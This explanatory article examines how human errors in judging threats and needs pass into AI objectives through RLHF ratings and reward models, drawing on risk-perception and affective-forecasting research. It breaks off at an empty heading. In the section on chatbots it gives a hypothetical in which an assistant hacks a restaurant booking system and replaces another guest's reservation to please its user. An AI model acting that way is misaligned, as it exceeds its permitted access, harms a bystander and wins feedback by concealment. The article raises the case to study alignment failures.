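# How human errors in judging threats and needs shape the objectives set for AI systems

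## How human judgments become an AI system's objective

People shape an AI system's objective by choosing the problem it works on, rating its outputs, and behaving in ways that engineers later interpret as preferences. People also overrate some dangers, neglect others, and often mispredict what will do them good, and these errors pass into the objective. A system that learns from such judgments can work exactly as its builders intended and still waste effort or do harm, because their intention was based on a mistake. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Work on it also draws on psychology, economics and philosophy, where scholars have debated for much longer what it means to want something and be wrong about it.

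In the spring of 2025, for example, an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, told Fox News that 40% of calls to the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, came from fraudsters (Fortune, 2025). He had reversed the statistic. The agency's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) reports that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud involves a phone call to change someone's bank details. If a thousand people call, ten of them are thieves, and another fifteen thieves use the website, then 40% of the frauds involve a call, but only 1% of the calls are fraudulent.

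In April the Social Security Administration (2025) announced software that would search for suspicious patterns in the accounts of people who claimed benefits by phone. The agency expected to flag perhaps 70,000 of 4.5 million claims a year, according to The Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) reported the first results. The software had flagged under 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and two claims looked likely to be fraudulent. Every claim had waited three days for the fraud check, and retirement processing had slowed by 25%.

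The agency then dropped the three-day hold. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency defended its wider effort by citing some 20,000 blocked attempts to change bank details and an estimated $19.9 million saved. But the claims check was meant to catch a different kind of fraud, and nobody had established how many of the blocked attempts came from thieves and how many from pensioners who gave up.

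A bad detector could also explain two hits in 110,000, but probably not entirely, since improper payments of every kind make up only 0.3% of what the agency pays in old-age, survivor and disability insurance, and fraud is a small fraction of that. The misread statistic may not have been the only motive for using the software. Still, the problem was the belief that made the software's job seem urgent. The software itself did that job, as far as anyone can tell. It is unclear whether it used machine learning, but that doesn't matter here.

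### Objectives, preferences and four ways to go wrong

An *objective* is whatever people build or train a system to bring about. They may write it down, the system may learn it, or it may be implicit in the data they supply. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the objective is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make large. A *policy* is the rule by which the system acts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After switching on and off many times, the thermostat may learn the policy "heat when the room is below 70".

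Nothing in this set-up tests whether 70 is a good number. A person chose it, and room temperature is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the person wants, presumably comfort. The number on the dial is an *expressed preference*, which is what someone says, rates or chooses. An *informed preference* is what the same person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and did not make the error in question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that people have such preferences and that bias merely hides them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, pointing to sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made one up on the spot.

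Suppose an engineer finds the room at 80°F. Someone's hand may have slipped on the dial. Errors like this are *noise*, because they go in different directions on different days. Or the parents of a newborn may have set the dial to 80 because they wrongly believe that a room at 70 endangers the child. This is a *misjudgement*, a systematic error about how likely or harmful something is or how well it will serve the person judging, and it pushes every setting in the same direction. The family may instead know all the facts, like the heat and be willing to pay for it. In that case, a neighbour who prefers 66 has different values, and no information will make them agree. Finally, the dial may be set to 70 but the sensor may sit by a draughty window, so the system fails to achieve a sound objective.

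All four explanations are consistent with the same room temperature, but each calls for a different repair. Misjudgement is the one at issue here. The other three matter because people easily confuse them with misjudgement.

The same confusion arises with chatbots. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, imagined asking an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another guest's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, which she would not have done had she known how the assistant got it, so her feedback does not reflect what she wants. In her other hypothetical, raters accurately report that they like a few emojis, but the training process extrapolates too far and produces a model that fills everything with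 them. Better-informed raters would fix the restaurant problem but would do little about the emojis.

### Where the judgment gets in

Human error can first enter when people choose the problem and the target. They start with a belief about what matters and pick something measurable to stand in for it. They then express this as an instruction, a written reward function or a set of labelled examples, which the system takes as given. In the Social Security case, people made this kind of mistake before the software examined any claims, so even an excellent detector would not have corrected it.

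People also rate outputs. A *rater* sees a request and two answers, and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a predictor that scores any answer, including those no rater saw.

The last way human judgments enter an objective is through ordinary behaviour. Clicks, reading time, a closed tab or a demonstration of a task can all be used to estimate what a person wants. When the estimate takes the form of a reward function, researchers call the procedure *inverse reinforcement learning*. Commercial systems often use cruder methods. From 2017 Facebook's ranking formula counted an emoji reaction as worth five "likes", according to internal documents behind The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the article's framing, and the headline can mislead, because "love" and "haha" received the same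 weight as "angry". Even with equal weights, somebody had to decide what a reaction indicates about the person who clicks it, and the formula then applied that decision to everyone's feed.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that ratings, demonstrations and hand-written reward functions all fit one mathematical description. In each case, a person chooses from a set of options, and the choice is evidence about the reward function they have in mind. For a rating, the options are the two answers on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. A hand-written reward function is a choice among the functions the designer might have written, so a system can treat it as evidence of what the designer wants and need not follow it literally. They also applied the idea to a person switching off a robot, and to a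 row of shoes by the door, which someone must have wanted tidy.

This description shows two places where the inference can fail. A system has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and according to the paper, a wrong guess can spoil the result. For example, someone may click on an angry post because the feed offered little else. The system also has to assume something about how well people choose.

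### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Human ratings shaped the chatbots that most people know through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned predictor of those ratings. Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They dropped the assumption that the environment supplies rewards and asked a human overseer to compare short clips of behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) then set the standard recipe for language models, which Lambert lays out as follows.

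1. Engineers start from a model that can only continue text, and train it on roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, until it answers questions instead of rambling on from them.
2. For tens of thousands of requests (33,000 in the original), the model writes several answers and raters compare them. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices. This is the *reward model*, and it returns a single number for any answer.
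3. The first model answers another batch of requests, about 31,000. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters. The language model is trained to raise those scores, which reflect whatever the reward model learned from the raters.

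Much of the information in raters' judgments is lost when they become training data. Some projects have raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer an answer, then keep only which answer they preferred for training. Raters also choose only the better of the answers they are shown, so if both are false, the one they pick still enters the data as the answer to imitate.

By 2026 RLHF was one training stage among several. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and use AI systems as raters. The share of preference data that still comes from people is not public for the leading models. People still decide which problems are worth checking and what the AI rater should look for, so part of the human judgment has moved from rating responses to choosing the training targets.

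### What the standard formula assumes about raters

To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, on the scale the rater supposedly has in mind, and b measures how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher reward. The formula assumes *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, which means that people usually choose the better option and err at random, less often when the difference is large. Such models are much older than AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Thurstone's 1927 work in psychology as an early example and adds that the approach has critics.

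If one answer has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, then with b = 1 the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time. With b = 3, the figure is 95%. With b = 0, the rater chooses at random, and as b grows without limit, the chance of picking the better answer approaches 100%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages.

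Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer from raters' votes how much better one answer is. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A and the engineer assumes b = 1, A must be about one unit better. If the engineer assumes b = 3, the same votes imply a gap of only a third of a unit, because raters that reliable would probably agree more often if the gap were larger.

So b is an assumption that somebody has to make about people. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best; a wider margin means a lower b. Horter and colleagues note that engineers typically fix one value for all raters and questions. According to Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, setting b too high does particular damage. In the extreme case, engineers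 assume that the rater never errs, and a single mistake is then enough to rule out the true reward function.

### Why more raters do not help with a shared mistake

The formula allows for only one kind of error. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the Linda problem, a classic of psychology. Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. That cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

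Imagine raters who compare a chatbot's correct answer to this question with the tempting wrong one. Suppose first that they all see the logic and value the correct answer one unit higher. With b = 1, each rater picks it 73% of the time. Among 100 raters, the share who pick it will typically be within four or five percentage points of 73%, and among 10,000, within half a point. Their random mistakes average out, so more data brings the estimate closer to the true difference in value.

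Now suppose that 60% of the raters share the fallacy and value the tempting answer one unit higher, while the rest value the correct answer one unit higher. The tempting answer's expected share of the votes is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or just under 55%. The correct answer would still tie or win by luck about one time in five in a sample of 100 votes, but almost never in a sample of 10,000, so the larger dataset makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

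A rater with a systematic error e chooses as if the gap between the answers were r(A) − r(B) + e. The votes carry information only about that sum, not its parts, so a reward model that fits them perfectly learns the error along with the preference. Changing b for everyone does not help, because no positive value makes a majority for the tempting answer count as evidence for the correct one. For problems like the emojis, Dragan recommends that the system stay unsure about what people want, but she concedes that it will still reach wrong conclusions if the feedback is systematically biased. Any correction has to draw on something outside the votes, and whether behaviour alone could ever supply it is disputed.

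Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging ratings works when raters understand the question alike, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort them. They think many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer meet these conditions, but judgments about harm seem to meet them less well. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistency skewed ratings in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

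If the errors were pure noise, dropping the people who made them most often should have left the average roughly unchanged. But the result does not establish that the remaining raters were right. Consistent people can share a mistake, as the Linda problem shows, and the inconsistent raters may have had different values as well as being less careful.

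## How people misjudge threats

Some of the clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from research on beliefs about danger, because psychologists can check these beliefs against official death records. Many people are badly wrong about what others die of. It is harder to explain why, and harder still to decide which of their fears are mistakes.

### Causes of death and availability

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Eugene, Oregon, to compare causes of death. The study used 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

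Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke as the more common cause of death. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many as tornadoes. Participants usually picked the more common cause of death when it was at least twice as common as the other, but they were often wrong when the difference was smaller. The League members, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town, got 77% of the pairs right, compared with 71% for the students.

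Another 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly, with one true figure as a guide. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Students who were told that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents guessed that botulism killed 379 people, when the true number was about two, and that diabetes killed 2,138, when it was nearly 39,000.

Some of this may be ordinary caution, because a person who doesn't know the right number and stays near a middling guess will go too high on small numbers and too low on large ones. The guide figure also affected the estimates, which were lower for most causes when students started from 1,000 deaths by electrocution. But caution doesn't explain why people guessed much higher for some causes than for others that were about equally common. Guesses were relatively high for homicides, floods and tornadoes, and relatively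 low for asthma, diabetes and strokes.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people were relying on *availability*, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described this rule of thumb a few years earlier. In 184 days of issues, readers of the local newspaper would have found reports of 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and no reports of deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

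Warning people about the problem made little difference. The researchers explained to one group of students how publicity and vividness could mislead them, showed them earlier participants' average answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs, and asked them to do better. About 54% of their answers were closer to the truth than those averages, compared with 52% among students who saw the averages without the explanation.

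The newspaper theory has held up less well than the errors it was meant to explain. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compares the American data from the 1970s with two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that also measured media coverage and people's estimates for largely the same causes of death. The media gave dramatic deaths disproportionate coverage in all three datasets, but only the American participants showed the same bias in their estimates. Together, the data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's judgments as if it did.

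The number of cases people knew of among their relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates in all three countries. This is still availability, but the examples come from people's own lives rather than the news. A twenty-year-old student probably knows more people who have been in car crashes than people who have had strokes, and so could misjudge which causes more deaths without reading any news. Pachur compared only the ranking of causes, which he acknowledges could hide subtler distortions. The students who thought accidents were 25 times as deadly as strokes were still wrong, but his result suggests that correcting news coverage would not be enough to correct their estimates.

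### Dread and unfamiliarity

People who know how many deaths a hazard causes may still fear it more than the number seems to warrant. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who had worked on the causes-of-death study, reviewed a decade of research on such fears in *Perception of risk* (1987). In the best-known study, he and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and another local civic group, and professional risk assessors to rate 30 activities and technologies. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

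The participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it is new. The experts and the public largely agreed on these ratings. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of nearly every scale. People saw it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

Slovic and his colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying scales in many overlapping ratings. One scale, which they called *dread*, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other measured unfamiliarity, and hazards scored high on it if they were new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Dread predicted public attitudes better than unfamiliarity did. People thought hazards that scored higher on dread were riskier, and they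 wanted the government to regulate them more strictly.

When the researchers asked how many people each of 30 hazards would kill in an average year, students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so a mistake about its usual death toll does not explain the public's ranking of it. Many expected enormous numbers of deaths in a disastrous year, and that belief could be wrong. But expected disasters explained only part of the pattern, because they mattered little for most of the other hazards.

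### Road deaths after September 2001

Dread can lead to deaths if it drives people from a safer activity to a more dangerous one. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that this happened after the terrorist attacks of 2001, when many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. He compared road deaths in the last three months of that year with the same months in the previous five years, and estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the count to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

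Nobody knows which of the dead would otherwise have flown, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the attacks. Su and colleagues (2009) offered another explanation in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. They found that road deaths and impaired driving had risen in the Northeast, closest to the attacks, and concluded that stress was making people drive worse.

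Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing states, and found that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. Distance from New York explained some of the increase in driving, but the amount of highway and the number of cars per inhabitant explained more, as one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. Stress could still account for some of the deaths, so 1,500 is better treated as a rough estimate than as a count.

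When people avoided planes after the September 11 attacks, nobody knew whether more hijackings were coming. But Sivak and Flannagan (2003), in *Flying and Driving After the September 11 Attacks*, calculated that attacks on the same scale would have had to occur about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving the same distance on rural interstate highways, which are among the safest roads in the country. A traveller who only wanted to arrive alive should therefore have flown, though the death statistics do not show that driving was a mistake for someone who could not bear to sit on a plane.

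### Neglect of probability and scale

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He relied partly on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked people to imagine facing either a short, painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 penalty, and to say what they would pay to avoid it.

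| | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid far more to avoid the penalty when it was nearly certain, but what they paid to avoid the shock rose by less than half, from $7 to $10, when its chance rose 99-fold. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents. Someone who would dread the shock for the whole experiment might reasonably pay $7, but most of that money would be for relief from fear rather than protection from shocks.

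*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports similar results. People demanded the same amount to accept a shock whether its chance was 1% or it was certain. After researchers vividly described arsenic in drinking water as a cause of cancer, people offered the same amount to remove it even when the risk was ten times as large. If two towns of equal size differ tenfold in this risk and spend the same amount to remove it, each dollar prevents ten times as many cancers in the more dangerous town. Officials who measured need by what residents offered to pay would miss this difference.

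People can neglect the scale of a harm. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), respondents said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The group told that 2,000 birds would die offered $80 on average, the group told 20,000 offered $78, and the group told 200,000 offered $88. Kahneman and his colleagues later suggested that respondents had pictured a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and offered an amount that reflected how they felt about that image.

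Exxon paid for the survey and had a stake in its results, because it faced claims for the Exxon Valdez oil spill and surveys of this kind could increase what it owed. The economist Michael Hanemann (1994) pointed out that the questionnaire also gave the bird losses as shares of the population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A respondent who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably have thought all three losses were small. Richard Carson (1997), another economist, reviewed more than 30 surveys and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits.

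So people do not always ignore scale, and those who do don't necessarily believe anything false. Every respondent in the bird survey saw the number of birds, but each group saw only one number, so no individual said that 2,000 birds were worth as much as 200,000. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the groups' answers or adds them up to set a budget.

### What happens when threats become rare

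People's idea of what counts as a threat can also change without their noticing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the sixth, 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the person was a threat. The researchers had made a scale of 60 faces by blending menacing faces with harmless ones in small steps. During the first 200 trials, half of the faces came from the threatening end of the scale.

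One group of students saw the same share of threatening faces throughout, and their judgments didn't change. For the other group, the share fell in steps to 6% by trial 351, and these students began to see threats in neutral faces that they would have judged harmless earlier.

The seventh experiment produced the same shift in a moral judgment. Eighty-four students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

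The researchers used a simpler task to find out whether people could resist the effect. Students saw up to 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, students called more of the purplish ones blue. It made no difference whether the change was gradual or sudden, and when blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed. The researchers also tried three remedies:

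- They warned students that blue dots would definitely become less common. The effect still appeared.
- They told students to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. The shift relative to the stable group was then larger than without the instruction, at 27.8 against 22.0 on the scale of the statistical model.
- They gave the same instruction and promised $10 to the five most consistent students. The shift fell to 15.3, about 30% less than with no instruction at all, but it did not disappear.

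Payment seems to have helped, then, although a slim chance of $10 is a weak incentive and a larger one might have done more.

It is not clear that these students made a mistake, because, as Levari and colleagues acknowledge, there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a face is threatening. They also think it is sensible for a shopper to accept speckled bananas when the yellow ones run out. A radiologist, however, should not broaden what counts as a tumour when tumours become rare. The students who tried to stay consistent and couldn't are the clearest case of error, because they failed to meet a standard they had been given in advance.

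The shift in standards can also make people underestimate how much a problem has shrunk. Imagine an inspector who finds ten dangerous buildings in a hundred. A few years later there are only two, but she also flags six borderline buildings that she would once have passed. Her count has fallen only from ten to eight, although by her original standard the problem has shrunk by 80%.

Research on visual search had found the opposite effect. In a simulation of airport baggage screening, people missed many more guns and knives when weapons became rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the contradiction to whether people got feedback on their answers. They had 51 people judge whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people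 called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the Harvard experiments, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue. In both conditions, they remained about as good at telling the colours apart but changed how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

The researchers think people with and without feedback were paying attention to different things. People who get no feedback may notice that they keep answering "not blue" and compensate by saying "blue" more often. Feedback shows people their errors, and when blue dots are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". A second experiment, in which people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, mostly confirmed this. But people who had feedback first kept their cautious standard after it stopped, and their idea of the rare shape did not expand.

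Feedback therefore only partly solves the problem, since it can replace false alarms with missed threats. Which error is worse depends on what the judge is looking for. People who rate how harmful chatbot requests are presumably seldom learn what the requests led to, so they are more like the group without feedback.

It is still unclear how widely the effect applies. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, questioned whether it is universal, because other researchers had found it in judgments of women's body size but not of men's. However, the study of young men (Devine and colleagues, 2024) did find a shift when muscular bodies became more or less common, though not when thin ones did. Perhaps people adjust their standards mainly for traits that matter to them.

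One explanation is that people judge each item by how it ranks among those they have seen recently. Once most of the menacing faces are gone, a middling face is among the most menacing left. Levari (2022) supported this explanation by showing that the effect shrank or vanished when he made the remaining examples of the rare category more extreme, so that the ambiguous items no longer stood out.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and its judgments shifted in the opposite direction. When the rare category made up 16% of the test items, the network missed 39% of them but classified nearly all the common items correctly. Training had rewarded it for matching labels based on a fixed cut-off, so its situation was closer to that of the people who received feedback. A network this simple is weak evidence about large AI models, but the result suggests that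 not every system that learns from a changing sequence will develop the human pattern. If people supply the labels, however, the system also learns their shifting standard.

### Is the public simply wrong?

In 1978, Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the public needed better education before it could make reasonable decisions about risk. By 1987 he was more sympathetic, arguing that lay people lacked some information but had a richer idea of risk than experts, who mostly counted deaths. The public also cared whether people had chosen a danger, as a skier does and a family living beside a chemical plant does not, even if both face the same chance of death. It also cared whether those who bore the danger shared in the benefits, and whether it could kill thousands at once.

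In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concluded instead that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary opinion. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he added that people often worry far more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks, and that terrorists exploit this. He wanted institutions that could keep unfounded fears from becoming policy.

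Much of the dispute is about what Slovic's ratings measure. People may fear nuclear power because it is involuntary and uncontrollable. Or they may fear it for some other reason, rate it badly on every scale, and cite consent and control afterwards to explain their fear. Correlations between ratings cannot show whether the fear or the judgments about consent and control came first. A better test would be to give people accurate information and see whether their ranking changes. If it does, at least part of their fear rested on a factual mistake.

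Sunstein's position has its own difficulty, because expert estimates contain value judgments too. Slovic's favourite example was American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell but deaths per thousand miners rose. Both figures are correct, but someone who needs a fixed amount of coal will prefer the first measure, and a miner will prefer the second. An engineer who told a system to reduce "the risk of coal mining" would have to choose between them, and could not make that choice from accident data alone.

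Even so, Slovic can agree with the other side that some judgments are errors without giving up his view of risk. The students who thought accidents killed more people than strokes were answering a question about numbers, and they were wrong whatever they thought about consent or fairness. Anyone who believes that driving is safer than flying is also wrong, as is the inspector who thinks that dangerous buildings are almost as common as before.

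The nuclear ranking is different, because people could rank nuclear power first while believing that it killed almost nobody in a normal year. Any factual error would have to be in what they expected from a disaster. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock is harder to classify. It is a mistake if the person wants to avoid shocks at a reasonable price, but may not be one if the person wants to stop worrying. An observer cannot tell which the person wants from the payment alone, and whether anyone may overrule the fear is a separate question.

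## How people misjudge their own needs and wants

Someone who knows every death rate can still choose badly by misjudging what they will enjoy, regret or get used to. Official records don't cover these feelings, so psychologists compare what people chose or predicted with what they felt later. This reveals some clear errors, though later feelings are not always the right standard.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

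*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a hypothetical man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is equally likely to use either toaster. An economist who judged his preferences by his choices would conclude that both toasters suit him equally well.

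The economist would be measuring *decision utility*, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in the eighteenth century. A system that infers rewards from choices learns decision utility, so it would reach the same conclusion about the toasters as the economist.

People with ordinary memories can make a similar mistake. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in the water for 90 seconds, and the experimenter secretly warmed it by one degree during the last 30. When the participants had to repeat one of the two trials, 69% chose the longer one, as did 65% of a second group of 37 people.

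Most participants chose the long trial because people seem to remember an episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end, with little weight given to how long it lasted. For 21 of the 32 participants, the pain eased noticeably in the last half minute of the long trial, from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of these 21 people chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who had felt little relief.

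Calling this an error requires a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues started from three assumptions: a neutral moment adds nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole episode worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole. They proved from these that the value of an episode must be the sum of the values of its moments over time. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, so it was worse. People who compared descriptions of such trials almost always picked the shorter one.

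The same quirk of memory may sometimes be useful. In a study of 682 patients having a colonoscopy, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return. If it does, a patient who cares about catching cancer early might reasonably accept the extra minute.

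These episodes were also short, and the people in them were passive, so the results don't show that people remember a job or a marriage by its worst moment and its end.

### Overestimating how long feelings last

People also mispredict how events will make them feel. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students who had never been through a romantic break-up how happy they would be two months after one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted 3.9 on average. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.4, about the same as those who had never had a break-up.

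Junior academics at the University of Texas made a similar mistake about being refused tenure, a permanent post. They expected their happiness to average 3.4 over the first five years after a refusal, but former colleagues who had been refused tenure in the previous five years reported 4.7. That figure is rough because it comes from only seven people. The academics' predictions for the next five years were about right, because they expected to have largely recovered by then.

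Both studies compared different people, so those who would suffer most from a break-up may cling to their relationships, and those who most dread losing tenure may work hardest to get it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore followed the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, expected their happiness to fall from 5.0 to 4.1 a month after a defeat, but it was actually 5.3. They had also begun to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, before he took office. The researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters for the follow-up, but tracking the same people rules out the possibility that the result came from comparing different kinds of people.

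Across the three studies, people greatly overestimated how bad they would feel after bad events but were nearly right about good ones. Gilbert and colleagues think this is because people overlook their own *psychological immune system*, the rationalisations and excuses that help them recover. In a later experiment, participants expected a job rejection to hurt for just as long whether it came from one interviewer or a unanimous panel, even though one interviewer's opinion is easier to dismiss.

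*Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the wellbeing research organisation Happier Lives Institute, reports that intense feelings tend to fade faster than mild ones, possibly because only a serious upset triggers the psychological defences that help people recover. If so, someone might go to great lengths to avoid being fired but put up with an irritating commute that makes them unhappy for longer than losing the job would.

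People can also overestimate how much they will enjoy something. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a buyer who overestimates the pleasure of a new car and would have done better to spend the money on something else. They attribute this error to *focalism*, the habit of thinking about one event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. A football fan who imagines the week after a big win thinks about the win and leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers asked fans to think through their other plans for the days after a game, the fans made more moderate predictions but still overestimated how much the result would affect them.

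### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some of this apparent error may come from the way researchers measured it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) point out in *Accuracy and Artifact* that a typical study asks people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later it asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to be about the event and answer the second about their whole lives.

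Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked 394 students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half predicted their general happiness and half predicted their happiness about the result, but the two groups gave almost identical answers. After Obama won, the researchers divided the students again and asked some about their general happiness and the others about their happiness about the result.

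The students who reported their general happiness appeared to have made the usual mistake, especially John McCain's supporters, who were much less unhappy than they had predicted. But McCain supporters who reported how they felt about the result were as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than expected. Predicted and reported happiness correlated at 0.89 when researchers asked about the result and at 0.30 when they asked about happiness in general.

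In a second study, between 75% and 81% of students who had answered a general question said they thought it was about the election. A third study, which used exam grades, found a fairly simple fix for a bias that had seemed stubborn. When two extra questions made clear what "in general" meant, the happiness students predicted after a disappointing grade rose from 4.3 to 5.1 on a nine-point scale.

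Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies and again found that people predicted their feelings about an event better than their general happiness some time afterwards. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert mainly attacked this analysis, writing that it left out many contrary studies, miscoded others and merged conditions meant to produce opposite results. They also thought the new experiments had other possible explanations. Levine's team repeated the analysis with the changes their critics wanted and found the same pattern.

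The two sides disagree less than the title of the reply suggests. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, and they did not directly test how long people expect feelings to last. They dispute the size of the error and whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself. The car buyer may predict exactly how good it will feel to think about the new car and misjudge only how often they will think about it. A user who is asked how happy a purchase would make them will probably answer with how they would feel while thinking about it.

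### The focusing illusion

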